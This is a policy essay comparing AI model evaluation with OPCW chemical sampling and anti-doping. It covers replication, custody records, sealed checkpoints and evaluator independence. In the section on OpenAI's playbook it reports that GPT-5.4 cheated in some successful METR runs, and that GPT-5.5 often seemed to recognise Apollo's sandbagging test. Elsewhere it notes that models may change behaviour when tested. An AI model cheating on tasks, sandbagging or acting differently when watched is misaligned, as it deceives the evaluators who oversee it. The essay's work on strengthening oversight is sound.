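In inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), staff of the inspected site normally take the samples at the inspectors' request and in their presence, according to the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The inspected country may keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate. The OPCW's Director-General is responsible for the security of the rest, and laboratories must return whatever they don't use.

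The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from its laboratory, describes splitting a sample into eight portions. The inspected country receives one as a reference, and the inspectors analyze two on site and set aside the other five in case they need outside laboratories.

Investigations of alleged attacks can follow a different order. After the attack in Syria on 21 August 2013, the United Nations team's samples reached the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands unsplit, late on 30 August, according to Forman and Gregg (2014) in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*. Staff there divided them and sent environmental samples to two laboratories and biomedical samples to two others. Preliminary reports from all four arrived by 10 September, and the investigators concluded that the attackers had used sarin. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes how two laboratories obtained matching results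 from one victim's tissues by several methods. Their agreement was stronger evidence than a B analysis usually provides, because the second laboratory did more than repeat the first one's work.

Outside laboratories also receive material that tests their work. According to conference slides by Havva Atas, the OPCW gives samples new codes before distributing them with a control, which contains a chemical the OPCW has added, and a blank, which contains similar material without that chemical. There is also a "method blank", for which the laboratory carries out its whole procedure without a sample to see whether its own equipment or solvents add anything.

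### The control sample in the Salisbury case

In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to have confidential information from the Swiss laboratory that had analysed samples for the OPCW. He said the samples contained BZ and an ingredient used to make it, and that BZ had been in Western arsenals but Russia had never developed it.

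OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explains that the ingredient, known as 3Q, was in a control sample that the OPCW had prepared and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two designated laboratories had found it and reported it, as they were supposed to.

The control worked as intended, but member countries could not fully check the explanation because the OPCW withholds the laboratories' complete reports to conceal which laboratories did the work. To reduce this problem, the OPCW could write down what each control contains and give member countries a hash of that statement before distributing the controls. If a dispute arose, it could release the statement without identifying any laboratory.

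The Salisbury laboratories agreed, but the Convention's general inspection rules don't specify what happens if two laboratories disagree. The OPCW compiles the laboratories' results in the inspection report, with details of their equipment and methods. If the report contains uncertainties, the Director-General asks the inspected country for clarification and, if that doesn't resolve them, informs the Executive Council, a body of 41 member countries. A conflict between the OPCW's laboratories could therefore end up before a political body, whereas anti-doping has a rule for conflicting results.

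### How laboratories keep their designation

Only designated laboratories may analyse authentic OPCW samples. Each needs outside accreditation and must take part in at least one proficiency test a year, with limited exceptions. In these tests, laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organisers know but the participants don't. One laboratory prepares the samples and another evaluates the answers. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* notes that the tests also cover chain of custody and reporting.

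To meet the OPCW's standard, a laboratory must earn three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. Exactly four have published grades below the standard: the Polish, Romanian and Japanese laboratories and one of India's two. A suspended laboratory receives no authentic samples. There are two tests a year, so a C stays in a laboratory's last three results for about a year and a half.

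Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026) describe one of the OPCW's laboratory tests in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a designated laboratory in the United States. Organisers add chemicals to solids or liquids at 1 to 50 parts per million, often with diesel fuel or other substances that make them harder to find. The laboratory must confirm each chemical by at least two techniques, and it fails the test if it makes one wrong identification. Koester and colleagues write that the laboratory then loses its designation, though the OPCW's rules allow a temporary suspension instead.

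In a 2023 test, the team compared an unknown chemical with a standard electronic library and found a strong match. They then made the matching chemical, and it behaved differently from the unknown in the same instrument. The library entry was wrong, and further analysis showed that the unknown was a breakdown product of mustard gas with the same chemical formula as the one they had made.

Two laboratories that trusted the library could have made the same mistake. Suppose each laboratory misidentifies 1% of samples. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same sample 0.01% of the time. If half of each laboratory's errors come from a library they share, both will be wrong about 0.5% of the time, fifty times as often. Singapore and Korea's joint AI tests had a similar weakness because both countries used Model D as the grader.

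### What is different about a model

The parallels that follow between AI evaluation and the WADA and OPCW systems are inferences from how those systems work. The documents described here do not make the comparison.

Urine and soil samples run out, but a developer can make any number of exact copies of a model's weights. However, unlike most urine samples, those copies are valuable enough to steal.

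Results from AI evaluations are harder to confirm than those from doping tests. A banned substance is either in the urine or not, while a model may complete a task in only some of its runs. If evaluators copied the B-sample rule and required one successful re-run, the re-run would fail to confirm a genuine finding 70% of the time for a model that succeeds in 30% of its runs. Unlike a chemical, a model may also recognise the test and change its behaviour.

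A model's performance also depends on the harness. Chemistry has a milder version of this problem. Forman and Gregg explain that instruments can survey environmental samples for unknown chemicals at around one part per million. At the much lower concentrations typical of blood and urine, analysts must already know which chemical they are looking for. A negative result therefore depends on the method in both fields. Chemists can measure the lowest concentration their method detects, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to show how much capability their elicitation would have missed.

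Chemical analysis uses up the sample, whereas an AI test leaves the model unchanged but may make the questions unfit for reuse. Evaluators could therefore keep the equivalent of a B bottle by writing twice as many questions as they need and sealing a randomly chosen half for use only in a dispute. That half could serve as a fresh test only once. It would also have to be large, because small sets may differ in difficulty, as FrontierMath's two groups of Tier 4 problems probably did.

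The most important difference in AI evaluations is who holds the sample. The developer usually chooses the checkpoint, runs it on its own computers and can withdraw it. Seals offer little protection when the party being tested has this much control. A 2016 investigation for WADA by the lawyer Richard McLaren found that Russian officials had secretly opened sealed bottles at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi and replaced the urine, which they could do because Russia ran the laboratory.

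### What evaluators could adopt

Keeping a sealed reference copy would work well for AI models if the developer were not the only one holding it. A neutral organisation could store an encrypted copy of the checkpoint, with the system prompt, filters and settings. The developer and the evaluator could each hold half of the decryption key, so that neither could open the copy alone. The developer would have to deposit its half with a third party, under agreed conditions for release, so that it could not block a re-test. A matching hash would show that the stored copy was the file recorded during testing.

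The OPCW's controls and blanks also have fairly direct equivalents.

| Material the laboratory tests | Fault it can reveal | Possible equivalent in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Control, with an added chemical | The laboratory misses or misidentifies a chemical | A model trained to misbehave in a known way, or transcripts with a known violation |
| Blank, without the chemical | The laboratory reports a chemical that isn't there | Transcripts that several people have checked and found free of violations |
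| Method blank, with no sample | The laboratory's equipment or solvents add something | The same harness and grader, with a program that does nothing in place of the model |

The last of these takes little effort, and evaluators could run it before every test. If a program that does nothing passes a task, the task or its grader is faulty. The other two work only if the human or automated graders can't tell the planted material from the rest.

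Proficiency tests for AI evaluators would need a different pass mark. Suppose an organiser gives an evaluator ten models, each with a different planted fault, and the evaluator has a 90% chance of finding each one. It would find all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a rule that allowed no mistakes would usually fail a good evaluator. A fair pass mark would limit the rates of missed faults and false alarms, measured over many models. The organiser would also have to plant new faults each time, because evaluators would learn to look for the old ones.

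Evaluators could also agree in advance on what counts as a conflict. Suppose two teams each run the same model 100 times on one task. If its true success rate is 50% in both set-ups, their scores will differ by no more than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points, about 95% of the time. The teams could agree that any larger gap obliges them to exchange transcripts and then run a re-test with one stated change.

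They would still need to decide which result stands until the re-test. Anti-doping favours the athlete, which reduces the risk of an unjust ban from a laboratory error. For a dangerous capability, the more cautious choice is to act on the higher score, because a genuine success shows that the model can do the task, while a second team's failure may only reflect weaker elicitation. The first team would have to show from its transcripts that the success was not due to a grading error or cheating. Developers could reasonably object that a careless evaluator might then hold up a release for months. A deadline for the re-test would limit the delay, but the developer would have to provide the model and enough computing power for the evaluators to meet it.

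## What current standards and laws require of evaluators

AI evaluation has few binding rules, and most guidance on how to run and report a test is voluntary. By contrast, anti-doping and chemical weapons inspection have binding rules about who holds a sample and who may retest it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has produced two of the main texts. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, and its first version is dated 4 December 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The other, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is an open letter dated 18 September. *Best Practice*, guidance from the government institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, came out in July 2026. OpenAI's *A shared playbook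 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a developer's recommendations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act.

The table shows each text's most relevant provisions on replication, custody records, shared protocols and disagreement. "None" means the text has no provision on that point.

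| Text | Force | Replication | Custody records | Shared protocols | Disclosure of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Enough access, computing and time for repeated testing | A checklist of the conditions the evaluator worked under | Common minimum conditions for evaluations | The evaluator controls how it presents its results |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Open letter | None, but companies should admit several evaluators | None, but companies should allow the release of evidence | None | Companies should let evaluators report how conclusions differ |
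| NAAIMES guidance | Voluntary guidance | Check whether others have reported results on the same benchmark | Record each change to the protocol, the reason and the effect | Score all models the same way; prompts may vary | Interpretation of results is out of scope |
| OpenAI's playbook | A company's recommendations | None | None, but reports should describe the tested system | A common baseline harness for OpenAI's models | None |
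| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, tied to a binding law | Evaluations must be reproducible | Detailed safety records for at least ten years | Common criteria of validity | The developer's report to regulators covers external evaluations |

### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

AEF-1 covers the conditions in which an evaluator works. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator must at least be able to send the model any prompts it chooses, and ideally can examine the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time for a thorough assessment, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of its work. A team trying to replicate another's finding would need all of these.

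The Forum's founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The September letter cites early adoption by METR, SecureBio and Transluce, but all three are founding members, so their adoption is little indication of whether other evaluators will use the standard.

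The standard applies to one evaluation at a time, and Adan and colleagues note that it presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be assessed. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of all ten member institutes in the government network's joint exercises. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, funding or model access had partial independence at most. In the network's 2025 exercise on agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks and annotated data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The researchers do not conclude that Kenya could not have repeated the tests, but an institute in that position would find it easier to question a result than to check it.

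*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the provider last month, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

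Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. He cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have revealed the talks even though the checklist did not ask about them. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, which could cover a job offer. But that rule leaves evaluators to judge what counts as a conflict, and a specific question with a look-back period would be easy to add.

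Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 prohibits the company under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly prohibit that company's competitors from doing so. He cites Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. He acknowledges that the investment does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example matters most when evaluators disagree, because a reader choosing between two conflicting findings about OpenAI would want to know that one came from a company partly owned by a rival.

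People involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after he wrote a post about their ties to the AI industry. They pointed him to AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence, and he responded in a second post.

Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator that wants to test a company's next model has a reason not to offend the company now. Better disclosure would not remove this conflict. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers supply the access and tokens it needs for the work. Evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, that they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

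### Permission to report disagreement

The September letter addresses disagreement most directly. Its signatories want companies to allow and encourage evaluators to "share how conclusions differ" among evaluators and between evaluators and the company's employees. The letter had more than 100 signatories at publication, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Jefferson Public Radio reported more than 200 in October.

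The letter's terms would permit evaluators to report disagreements but not require them to. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the outside team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so readers had to compare the two reports themselves to find where they conflicted over motive and altered transcripts. The letter would have allowed the team to publish a list of these conflicts, but it would not have required OpenAI to exchange drafts so that the team could compile one.

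The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas". A company could do this by assigning cybersecurity to one group and biology to another. Each group might disagree with the company's staff, but the groups would not be testing the same questions, so they could not replicate each other's results or report disagreements with each other.

The letter is more specific about redactions. Companies could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face inquiry had let the company remove any non-public information.

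Anthropic's redactions in November show how much would still depend on how the letter's exceptions are interpreted. METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. Both reasons would probably fit the letter's exceptions for intellectual property and public safety. The main change under the letter would then be a time limit on the redactions, after which outsiders could see the evidence.

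Evaluators also hold back comparisons on their own initiative. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It stands by its conclusions, but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should learn. The letter cites this report as an early use of AEF-1, so following that standard had not settled what they should learn.

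### What to record about a test

The NAAIMES guidance is the most practical of the texts, but its scope is narrow. It covers automated tests, in which a program or another model grades the answers, and is written for evaluators who are using an existing test. It leaves out uplift studies and tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, and of agents, though the institutes note that many of the practices also apply to agent tests. Singapore's low GSM8K score in the 2024 pilot would fall within the scope, but the biology trial and Palisade's shutdown experiments would not.

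Within that scope, the institutes address several causes of earlier disputes. An evaluator that changes its protocol during testing should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would give a later team much of what it needs to explain why its own score differs. Evaluators should inspect test items by hand where possible, which might reveal a missing file or a faulty answer key. They should also compare automated grading with human judgements on a representative sample, which would have exposed the lenient language-model grader in Im's study.

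Under the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always use the same criteria and graders, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants the best performance from each model may need different prompts for each, while one who wants to know whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another should keep the prompt fixed. Two evaluators with different stated purposes could therefore both follow the guidance and still report different scores.

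These ideas draw on NIST's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, which is also voluntary. The institutes take from it three principles for designing a protocol: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. Controlling costs can conflict with the other two principles, and the institutes acknowledge that whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice is an open question. Anyone writing a rule that requires replication would have to settle it.

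Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should state which risks or opportunities they are testing for and what type of user the test represents. A typical user, an expert and a malicious user may get very different results from the same model. UK AISI reports that participants at a meeting of the network had not agreed on how much evaluators should publish about concerning capabilities, since others might then reproduce them, or on how flexible a standard report template should be.

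### OpenAI's recommendations

OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to state whether a test supports a claim about the most a model can do, how models compare under the same conditions, or how well safeguards withstand an attack. Each claim calls for a different harness. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance.

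This would resolve some apparent disagreements without new tests. For example, ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra support different kinds of claim, though OpenAI's launch table made the distinction less clear three months later. The playbook is written for third-party evaluators, but readers need the same information from developers.

The playbook also lists what a report should contain, subject to security and confidentiality. The evaluator should describe the tasks, the model and its settings, the harness, the safeguards and the elicitation methods. It should also report the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, including the cost per success where relevant. For example, if an attack works in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker who can keep trying would pay an average of $400 per success, so the low success rate alone would understate the danger.

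Evaluators should also report how they checked for faults such as leaked answers, broken tasks and refusals, and how these affected the score. OpenAI gives the example of METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had cheated in some of the successful runs. In another example, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model scored at least 99.6% on every version of the test, but the scores alone would have been more reassuring than the evidence justified. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples in which a high score might lead to restrictions, and in none of the others.

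These items would form part of a chain-of-custody record, but the playbook does not ask evaluators to identify the checkpoint by a hash, list who has seen the questions, account for discarded runs, or show that nobody has altered the transcripts. A reader could therefore learn how the evaluator tested a model but could not confirm that it was the version on sale.

OpenAI proposes one shared procedure, in which outside teams that test its models' capabilities run at least a baseline on Codex, its own software for coding agents. This would make their results easier to compare and reduce the risk that a poor harness leads teams to underestimate what the model can do. However, a fault in Codex could then affect every team's baseline in the same way. Outsiders can inspect the open-source command-line version, but a second harness from another organisation would be a better check.

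### Reproducibility and records in the EU

The AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Code of Practice sets out a way to meet those duties. According to the NAAIMES guidance, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

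Internal validity means that the score reflects the ability under test and not a fault in the procedure. Singapore's first GSM8K score lacked it. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the evaluation gets a consistent result. An evaluation can be reproducible even if nobody has repeated it, so this requirement is weaker than requiring every result to be replicated, but it gives regulators a reason to ask for the code, settings and records that a second team would need.

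The Code also requires signatories to keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years, and reports of serious incidents for at least five, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories' reports on a model's risks should also document external evaluations. Ten years is long enough for most re-analyses, though a developer that holds the only copy of a record could still alter it.

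The European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, is developing a system for scoring external evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and in testing, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts suggested clarifications, particularly on how to score financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office may still change its views.

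Such a score would help regulators decide how much weight to give an evaluator's findings, but it would not show that a particular finding is correct. Singapore's institute had no financial stake in the model it tested in the 2024 pilot, and the first score it gave the model was still wrong.

Elsewhere, most rules let developers assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions, of which 90 (66%) involve self-assessment and 30 (22%) accept assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both. Most of the independent checks come from financial supervision and data protection rules. For example, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires licensed financial institutions to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. These reviews protect the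 institutions' systems but need not cover whether a supplier's model has dangerous capabilities.

### California's laws and the White House accord

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a register of evaluators. The state has not yet decided some of the questions that matter most for replication and records, including whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on both, and Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that the group was due to make its recommendations in November.

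Rules on repeating tests and keeping evidence would naturally belong in a definition of an adequate audit. Without such a definition, the public can use a register to see who evaluated a model, and a developer could perhaps use it to find a second evaluator, but neither evaluator could learn from it what to do if their results conflicted.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could keep that pledge by working with a single evaluator. That evaluator might contradict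 the company, but there would be no second outside result to compare with the evaluator's. NPR also reports that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and face an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

Congress is considering the Frontier Act, which would put testing requirements into federal law. Nearly 30 countries have supported an international statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry.

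### What developers promise in writing

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave every company a score, a supporting quotation and a reason, so outsiders can check each judgement.

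OpenAI scored 25% on third-party replication of evaluations. On another criterion in the same study, having a senior executive dedicated to risk, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 received 25% because their frameworks mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail, while Anthropic received 75% for a detailed description. If the study's team applied a similar standard to replication, OpenAI's framework contained a partial or vague commitment, and a reader could not tell from it when a second team would repeat a test.

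Other developers' frameworks were also weak overall. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore make much stronger commitments by copying one another, but they would still fall well short of the standard the team took from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could at least confirm that the company had kept its records as promised.

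These scores cover only what companies had written by late 2025, so they can miss what companies did in practice. OpenAI had already given outside teams early checkpoints of several models, which is more than a score of 25% might suggest. A company could also promise replication and then give the second team too little time or access to carry it out. The team that assigned the scores acknowledges that scoring involves subjective judgement and that it checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were.

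Companies also revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company published a change log. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to frameworks that companies have since rewritten.

The Frontier Model Forum gives developers similar discretion. Under its guidance, they "may" engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, depending on the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk.

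California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. If a company promised that a second team would replicate every finding about a dangerous capability before release, releasing a model without that replication could break the law. A promise to consider outside testing where appropriate would be much harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep its promises vague.

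## Should replication, custody and shared protocols be required?

Existing rules largely leave replication, custody and shared protocols to evaluators and developers. Lawmakers or standards bodies could require any one of them without the others. For example, they could require evaluators to keep custody records but let them decide whether a test needs repeating. The burdens would also differ, since replication takes time and scarce staff, custody records can expose information that evaluators and developers want to keep private, and shared protocols restrict how evaluators work.

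### Whether someone must repeat the test

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the government institutes' network agrees evaluations should be "in principle, repeatable". Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, wants evaluators to share enough for others to replicate their work "where feasible", but neither the network nor ISED requires anyone to repeat the test.

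One argument for going further is that a team often can't see its own errors. Singapore's first GSM8K score seemed plausible until the institutes compared it with the other two. Conflicts of interest are another. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that paying auditors the same whatever they find isn't enough, because they may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. A second team could expose this bias, but probably not if the same developer had chosen and paid both teams.

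The most immediate objection to requiring replication is lack of time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or even re-run the ones that failed. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A second team that started after the first had finished would need about the same amount of time, and the model might change so much by then that neither result described the released version. Two teams could work at the same time, but the developer would need more staff to support them.

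Replication after release would avoid the delay, but the developer would have to keep the tested version available after newer models replaced it. Replication at that stage would come too late for a model whose weights the public can download.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts hold shares in AI developers, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a replication requirement suddenly doubled the demand for evaluators, the second teams might be less skilled or less independent. Teams from such a small field may also use the same software and make the same mistakes.

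The cost of replication depends on the kind of test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database of more than 200,000 evaluation results and conservatively estimates that reproducing the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a few dollars per result. The estimate leaves out agent tests, repeated runs and human graders, all of which cost far more. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a limited outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If a model cost $20 million to train, a second audit at $600,000 would add 3% to that cost. Large developers can afford that, but cost is a stronger objection for human studies such as the biology trial.

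### Replicating only the results that decide a release

A compromise would be to require replication only when a result determines whether a developer releases a model. Charnock and colleagues do not propose compulsory replication, but they take a similar approach to access and consider the deepest access suitable when deployment decisions depend on the evaluation.

Someone would have to decide which results the requirements apply to. If the developer decided, it could avoid the requirements by saying that no single test had been decisive. The evaluator might avoid choosing results that would embarrass a company whose next model it hopes to test. A regulator would have neither problem, but it would need to understand the developer's reasoning long before the release.

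A regulator could instead draw the results at random from everything the developer cites as a reason for release, after the developer has committed to the list. If a developer cites 40 results and has misreported 4 of them, a random sample of 10 would include at least one misreported result with probability

1 − C(36,10) / C(40,10) ≈ 0.70.

Whether a second team replicates alarming or reassuring results matters even more. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a dangerous capability, and that a test misses it in 30% of those models and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. The table shows the average outcome if the second team's errors are independent of the first team's.

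| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No replication | 6 | 4 |
| Replicate alarming results, and drop any that fail | 10 | 0 |
| Replicate reassuring results, and act on any new alarm | 2 | 8 |

Requiring replication of reassuring results, which permit a release, is safer than requiring it of alarming ones. A developer would naturally want a second opinion on an alarming result, since that result could delay its product, but replicating only alarming results would make the test miss more dangerous models than it would without replication. Replicating reassuring results doubles the number of false alarms, so the developer would need a quick way to challenge them.

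### What the HELM re-run showed about records

The main argument for requiring custody records is that nobody can create them once a dispute has begun. Batzner and colleagues demonstrate this with HELM, a public collection of language-model benchmarks from Stanford University that mainly measures capability. They took the official records of three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks, ran the same tests themselves, and compared the scores question by question.

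On the Entity-Matching benchmark, the official run and the new one had no questions in common, although both had followed the same HELM recipe. The team traced this to a change in how the data-processing software ordered rows. On a reasoning benchmark, the model Pythia's official answers were blank and scored zero, but in the new run it gave real answers and scored slightly above zero. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers. Some smaller differences remained unexplained.

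Someone with only the average scores could have mistaken any of these differences for chance, but the stored questions and answers showed which ones were not due to chance. A hash of the official question set would have revealed the Entity-Matching problem before anyone reran the test.

The records could not explain everything, because they often lacked details of how the model had been run. Across the whole database, 98% of results don't identify the service that ran the model. In an average reporting format, 77% of results omit the temperature setting. Voluntary reporting evidently leaves out much of the information needed to settle a later dispute, which is a reason to require some items.

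Batzner and colleagues nevertheless accept incomplete records, because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. That makes sense for an archive. A rule for new safety tests would not have this problem, since evaluators can record the settings as they go. It could usefully copy the database's policy on corrections. Nobody may edit an accepted record, so contributors must publish any correction or retraction openly.

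### Protecting the developer's secrets and the evaluator's

Custody records could expose confidential information. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this conflict with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private. R_M and R_E are what the owner and the evaluator each require from the other. They have a mutual privacy problem when

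P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. A developer, for example, may want to watch the evaluator's activity to make sure that it stays within agreed limits, but would then see the test questions.

A badly drafted custody rule would enlarge both overlaps. If the developer had to log every prompt, it would have a permanent copy of the questions. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by having each side keep its own material and give the other only hashes and dates. Even the exact version of a model can reveal something about how the developer built it, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest identifying versions by arbitrary codes.

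Security is a more serious concern when outsiders hold the model itself. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped the risks of outside access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The risks include theft of the model, tampering, stolen login details, and accounts that stay open after the work ends. In 2023, for example, the full weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public file-sharing network after Meta shared the model with approved researchers.

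Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples don't necessarily involve evaluators. The LLaMA leak is still a good reason for caution about depositing checkpoints with outsiders. But a log of hashes, dates and software versions would be of little use to a thief, so the leak is not a good reason to refuse one.

Evaluators have had less protection. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may be unable to verify a developer's promise not to keep data from tests run on its servers. For this reason, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld its fully private set.

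Secure facilities address part of the problem. Companies negotiating a merger often use a "clean room", an isolated environment in which a restricted team examines confidential files, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for audits. A clean room protects the developer's secrets, but if the developer runs it, the evaluator's questions are still exposed. Secure hardware could in principle protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which the evaluator could still see the model's architecture.

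Another option is to embed evaluators inside the developer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this allows deeper access under stronger security controls, and calls for continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least once a quarter. The original records would presumably stay with the developer, as they did in the Hugging Face inquiry, so an embedded team would still need to regularly send hashes of them to someone outside.

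Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary that could see the whole evaluation and confirm the relevant facts to each side. The OPCW's Director-General plays a similar role in securing chemical samples. An intermediary needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust it. Both sides would probably accept an intermediary that held only hashes and dates more readily than one that held models and questions. With only hashes and dates, it could determine whether someone had altered a file but not how to interpret the file's contents.

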